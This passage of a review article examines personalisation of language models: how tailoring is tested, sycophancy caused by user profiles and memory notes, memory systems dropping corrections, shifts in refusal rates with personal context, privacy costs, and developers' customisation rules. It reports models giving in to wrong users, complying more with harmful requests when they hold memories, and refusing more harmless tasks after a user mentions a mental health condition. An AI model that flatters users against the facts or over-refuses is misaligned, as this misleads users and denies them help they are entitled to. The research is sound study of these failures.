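The result is 1 when the two lists are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. For the bank and the model above, it is 0.6.

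On 1,000 fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the similarity between a model's weighting of the facts and the court's ranged from −0.21 to 0.84 across ten models. Models with higher similarity also matched the court's decisions more often, with a correlation of 0.85, so accuracy alone would have been a reasonable guide to similarity in that setting.

On consumer credit decisions from a German dataset, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, but their accuracy was similar, at 52.5% and 48.3%. Half of the applicants in the test were good risks, so approving everybody or nobody would have scored 50%. The models had similar scores because both did about as well as chance, not because they had found different routes to the right answer. Reporting the approval rate next to the accuracy would have exposed the difference.

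Weller and Barkett also tried putting the organisation's weights in the prompt. On the court cases, this greatly improved the match for some models that had matched poorly, but on the credit decisions no model's similarity rose above 0.21. A closer match isn't always desirable, because the historical credit decisions gave weight to applicants' sex and to whether they were foreign workers, so a model that copied them could also copy discrimination.

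### What a sound test needs

The same five elements are useful for all three targets, but they take a different form for each.

| | One person | A group | A population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | The user judges the answers | Members answer the same questions as the model | A representative sample answers the same questions |
| Held-out tasks | Tasks not used for the tailoring | New questions, with some members held back | New questions, ideally from a later survey |
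| Human baseline | The user's consistency when judging again, or their own writing | How well half the members' answers predict the other half's | The difference between two random halves of the sample |
| Non-personalised control | The same model without the user's data | The same model without the group's name or data | The default model |
| Wrong-person control | An answer tailored to another user | An answer tailored to another group | An answer tailored to another population |

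The human baseline shows how high a score could reasonably be. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes an earlier test of digital twins in which accuracy was about 0.72, or 0.88 after dividing by how consistently people repeated their own answers. Those people therefore scored about 0.82 against themselves, which is the practical limit for a twin. Controls are still necessary, because twins that Peng and colleagues built from the same dataset were barely more accurate than models that knew only demographic facts. For writing style, the natural baseline is other text by the same person. PersonalBench's judge failed that check by accepting some imitations more often than the author's real posts. Most studies of how similar models' answers are to one another have no human baseline.

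The wrong-person control tests whether a model is tailoring its answers to the user or just writing better answers. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) proposes a version for simulated users, in which researchers compare results from correct profiles, shuffled profiles and no profile. Volunteers in the trial of reward factorisation preferred personalised answers 67% of the time, but the trial had no such control.

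Suppose a user prefers answers tailored to them over generic ones 65% of the time, and answers tailored to a stranger over generic ones 55% of the time. Only the 10-point difference comes from knowing the user. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 750 comparisons, split between the two kinds. Showing the user both tailored answers side by side is more efficient. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the user would choose their own version about 60% of the time, and about 190 comparisons would be enough to distinguish that from chance.

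## What tailoring costs, and the limits developers set

Even in a well-designed test, a user can prefer a tailored answer that leaves them worse off, because people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. Tailoring can also change which requests a model refuses, and it requires personal data.

### Agreement in place of accuracy

Suppose one rater in ten wrongly believes that antibiotics cure colds and prefers answers that agree. If a developer fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons, the other nine outvote this rater and the correct answer scores higher. If the developer fits the reward model to this rater alone, the wrong answer scores higher. Pooling therefore gives some protection against individual mistakes, and personal rewards remove it. A profile in the prompt can have a similar effect without retraining, because the model can use it to guess what the user would like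 to hear. Researchers call this excessive agreement with users sycophancy.

Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or needs to hear an objection. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore count agreement as inappropriate only when the answer endorses a claim that needs correction or qualification. They first looked for a cause in three public datasets of human comparisons. People chose the more agreeable answer more often, but only by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Arena votes and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and often in cases where the user was right. These comparisons therefore show no strong general preference for flattery, but even a mild preference can matter because RLHF with a weak KL penalty magnifies it.

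Tailoring a model to a value can accidentally make it more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning agreement. Its rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model under rules for 20 values they had picked as likely to increase sycophancy. Copies trained to favour a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% for copies trained to favour its opposite. With 20 random values, favouring the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

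User profiles had a larger effect. The researchers gave 14 models a set of 3,298 messages, each written for a particular invented user and designed to draw undue agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised undue agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the extra text was not the cause. When a long run of unrelated science and coding questions came between the profile and the message, the increase fell to 2.4 points. Because the messages were designed to draw undue agreement, these figures don't show how often ordinary users get it.

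In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without context from 38 American students' real conversations with a model over two weeks. Memory profiles drawn from those conversations increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

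### What memory does to correct answers

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy directly. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception, then asked a model a multiple-choice question on the same point. The model saw no context, the whole conversation, or only the notes a commercial memory system extracted from it. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2. The last column covers questions the model answered correctly without context.

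| What GPT-5.2 saw | Correct, science and medicine | Correct, moral questions | Switched to the user's wrong answer, moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 87.9% | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| Whole conversation | 87.9% | 89.7% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 85.7% | 78.6% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 86.3% | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 85.7% | 55.7% | 41.2% |

The loss occurs largely because these systems record what the user claimed and often drop the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the results were almost the same whether the assistant had challenged the user's moral view or supported it. However, the rate of switching fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake. Bensal and colleagues reduced the problem by storing the assistant's replies too, or by summarising the whole conversation.

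On science and medicine questions, the loss was about two percentage points. The results on moral questions are harder to interpret. The answers counted as correct rest on strong agreement among crowdworkers, but a model that applies a user's own moral norm is doing roughly what steerable pluralism requires. The fault is that the model does so unasked, because of one remark in an old conversation. Notes also helped when the user had been right and the model wrong, leading the model to correct itself on 72–87% of the moral questions.

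People who rely on a model may also pick up its wrong answers. In *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), small language models played students who asked a larger model factual questions they couldn't answer. The students ended up about 10% less accurate when the larger model had a user's history in its prompt than when it didn't. Human students might have noticed some of the errors. The researchers' remedy is a form of activation steering. A probe estimates whether the history is distorting an answer, and the system then weakens or removes the shift the history caused.

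Kelley and Riedl (2026) found contrary evidence in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They gave nine models random user profiles. On law and philosophy questions with known answers, the profiles did not systematically make models more likely to accept a wrong answer that the user insisted on. In personal advice, models with a profile were warmer but also challenged the user's view of the problem more often. They became more open to the user's position only in debates.

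These results conflict less than they seem to. Kelley and Riedl's profiles described age, work and personality, which had no connection with the question. The notes in the memory experiment contained the misconception itself, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message to fit its profile. Describing the user to a model appears to harm its accuracy less than telling it what the user already believes about the question.

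### The case for showing disagreement

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, May 2026) argues that sycophancy is a failure of pluralism as well as of accuracy. A model's answers can cover every view in a population even if each user hears only their own view and never encounters disagreement.

Researchers wrote 198 two-message exchanges about subjects such as health, money and relationships. In each, the user makes a contestable claim and then insists on it without giving a new reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of the exchanges. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of them, did so in 81%. Coders judged that 49% of Claude's shifts and 62% of GPT-4o's were simply giving in.

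The researchers propose three habits for a model: marking its view as one among several, naming the conflict between views, and changing position only for a reason. They score each reply under pressure as

$$S \times G \times R$$

*S* is 1 if the reply marks its view as partial, and *G* is 1 if it identifies the conflict. *R* ranges from 0 if the reply gives in to 1 if it holds firm with reasons or changes position for a good reason. Claude averaged 0.21 and GPT-4o averaged 0.14.

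These figures probably make the models look worse than they were. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so moving towards the user was sometimes right. Coders also had to record unclear cases as giving in. And because the score multiplies its components, a model that firmly rejects the claim that vaccines cause autism gets zero unless it also presents its own view as partial. The paper acknowledges that its idea of a good reason is contestable, and it warns developers not to train on the score, since models could learn to add empty phrases about other views. Its suggestions for chat interfaces are easier to adopt, such as showing a model's earlier position next to the revised one, with a label for whether new evidence or the user's insistence led to the change.

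### Refusing too little and too much

Personal context can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmless memories of a user's everyday life, followed by harmful requests. With each of five memory systems, the models complied more often than without memories. The smallest relative increase was from 23% to 27% of requests, and the largest was from 9% to 31%. The researchers attribute this to related memories making a harmful request look innocent. Adding a step that checks for this mistake reduced the effect.

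*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested how a short user biography affects models' refusals of tasks that require several steps and the use of tools. DeepSeek 3.2 refused 48% of harmful tasks without a biography, 57% with one that mentioned an ordinary job and hobbies, and 62% when the biography also included the sentence "I have a mental health condition." Refusals of harmless tasks rose too. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 28% of them without a biography, 38% with one, and 46% when it mentioned the condition. Many of the differences for individual models were too small to rule out chance, but the direction was fairly consistent. People who tell an assistant about a mental health condition may therefore get less help with ordinary work.

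The two studies used different kinds of context. Guo and colleagues' systems retrieved memories related to the request, and compliance rose most when the memory and the request were about the same subject, whereas the biography in Yildirim's study was unrelated to the task. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that, at the start of a conversation, models given a persona to play answered more harmful requests than the default model and also refused more harmless ones. Developers therefore need to test both whether a model complies with harmful requests and whether it refuses harmless ones, using the kinds of context their product supplies.

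A fine-tuning method that can change a model's behaviour with a handful of examples could also undo its safety training.

### What a service has to store

The amount of personal data that tailoring uses depends on the method. The blunt employee's instruction, "two lines, no greeting", reveals almost nothing. Few-shot prompting requires whole emails, and a memory feature may keep notes about a user's work or health. Reward factorisation reduces a person's choices to a few weights, and a steering vector can be a list of several thousand numbers. Nobody can read such a list like an email, but it still carries information about the person, since steering with a predicted vector made authors easier to identify.

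A service can also infer sensitive facts from ordinary conversations. The students in Jain and colleagues' study had sent an average of 90 queries each. From these conversations, GPT-4.1 Mini described the political views of 71% of the students somewhat accurately, by the students' own ratings, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. Deleting individual notes gives users little protection if the service keeps the conversations.

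Storing an adapter on the user's device solves part of the privacy problem. With InMyStyle, for example, no company receives the writer's texts, but the model has to be small enough to run on the writer's computer. If the main model runs on a company's servers, the adapter usually has to go there too. An adapter may also reproduce phrases from its training texts, so anyone who obtains the file could learn something about the emails it was trained on and the people they mention.

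### Different accounts of the same facts

Two neighbours who ask about the same tax bill could each get an explanation that suits their politics. To test for this, Jain and colleagues had the students rate how well political explanations reflected their views. When a model guessed a student's views correctly, its explanations scored about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale than when it did not. Without a correct guess, adding the student's conversations did not make the explanations reflect the student's views any better.

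Defenders of personalisation can reply that different explanations need not contain different facts. A shopkeeper and an accountant may each be better served by an explanation of the bill that starts from their own concerns. Tailoring becomes harmful when it leaves out or alters facts that the user would rather not hear. The students' ratings don't show whether the answers did this, and the study did not track whether the students' beliefs diverged.

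A model may also change the preferences it is meant to satisfy over time. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on psychology and economics to argue that people have preferences at several levels, from momentary wants to goals, identity and lasting values, and that using a technology reshapes them. A student may always choose a finished essay over a hint and still want to become a better writer. A reward model fitted to those choices captures only the momentary want, and each finished essay makes the student more dependent on getting the next one. Kanwal and Tran would judge a system by how it changes people's preferences and whether those people would endorse the change on reflection. Their argument is theoretical, and developers would still have to distinguish healthy changes from harmful ones, which is difficult.

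Kelley and Riedl simulated a conflict of this kind. One copy of a Qwen model advised another, which played a user who had a long-term goal but strongly wanted to avoid the effort it required. Giving the adviser a profile of the user made no significant difference over ten rounds. The adviser gave in more often when the user argued from personal experience.

### The case for a common default

A single default avoids many of these problems. Colleagues who ask the same question get similar answers, so they can compare them and notice errors. A single default also needs no personal data and is much easier to test. Testing one model on Bhattacharjee and colleagues' 3,298 messages takes one answer per message. Repeating the test under all 13 versions of the context in their study takes almost 43,000 answers, and a real service has as many contexts as users.

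People may also want less tailoring than developers assume. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to their own questions, and some of the answers drew on their stored memories. They did not consistently prefer the answers that used memories, and they judged heavier personalisation less favourably. Automatic evaluators favoured the answers with memories more often than the people did, so a developer who relied on these evaluators would personalise too much.

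But a common default isn't neutral, because it fits some groups' opinions better than others'. It also leaves the chatty employee rewriting drafts.

### Whose values a model should answer to

In 2023, Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and Hale proposed a three-tier compromise called "personalisation within bounds". Governments would prohibit some outputs, such as illegal content, for everyone. Companies could add restrictions or requirements for their own products. Individual users could then tailor the model within those limits. The proposal specifies who may overrule whom, but not where each limit should lie or how users could contest one.

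Writers in 2026 have concentrated on those questions. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues want AI to help people flourish, but they see an obvious danger of paternalism. The group, which includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes that users and communities should choose the goals themselves, and favours many centres of oversight over one. One user could authorise a model to hold them to a long-term aim, such as learning to write, while another could ask it simply to follow instructions. This kind of consent answers the charge of paternalism for choices that affect only the user.

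Many choices also affect other people. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats alignment as a problem of delegation, like that between an employer and an employee. A model can go wrong because its objective is faulty, because people can't see what it is doing, or because it puts some people's interests over those of others. Better engineering may reduce the first two problems without reducing the third. For example, a model may write exactly the blunt email a user asked for, but the bereaved colleague who receives it had no say. LaCroix concludes that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what tradeoffs, and that institutions have to keep renegotiating the answer. This explains why no tailoring method can settle the question, though it gives developers little help in choosing a default.

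### What OpenAI and Anthropic let people change

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for their models that resemble Kirk and colleagues' tiers, except that the companies set the outer limits themselves. Both companies revise their rules from time to time. The details below come from Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude and the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec.

Under Anthropic's constitution, operators (businesses that build products on Claude) can adjust its default behaviour within the company's limits, and users can adjust it further as far as the operator allows. An operator can give Claude another name and personality, confine it to certain subjects, or change its default of giving balanced information on contested political questions. A user can ask for crude language or harsh feedback. Nobody can remove the hard constraints, such as the ban on helping to create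 biological weapons. Operators also can't make Claude work against its users, or have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root-level rules, such as the ban on sexual content involving minors, apply no matter what anyone asks. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by developers' instructions and then users' instructions. Guidelines rank lowest. They mostly cover matters such as style, and the model can set them aside without an explicit request if the context or the user's history suggests it. ChatGPT's settings for warmth, emoji and lists also adjust style. The blunt employee could therefore get two-line emails by asking for them, choosing settings or having a history of preferring them.

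Both companies tell their models not to flatter users. OpenAI, which had to withdraw a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, adds that how a user phrases an objective question should not change the facts in the answer. This permits a model to adapt its manner to the user while keeping the substance fixed. Models don't reliably do this. In the experiments with memory, notes meant to make an assistant more helpful also changed which answers it gave.
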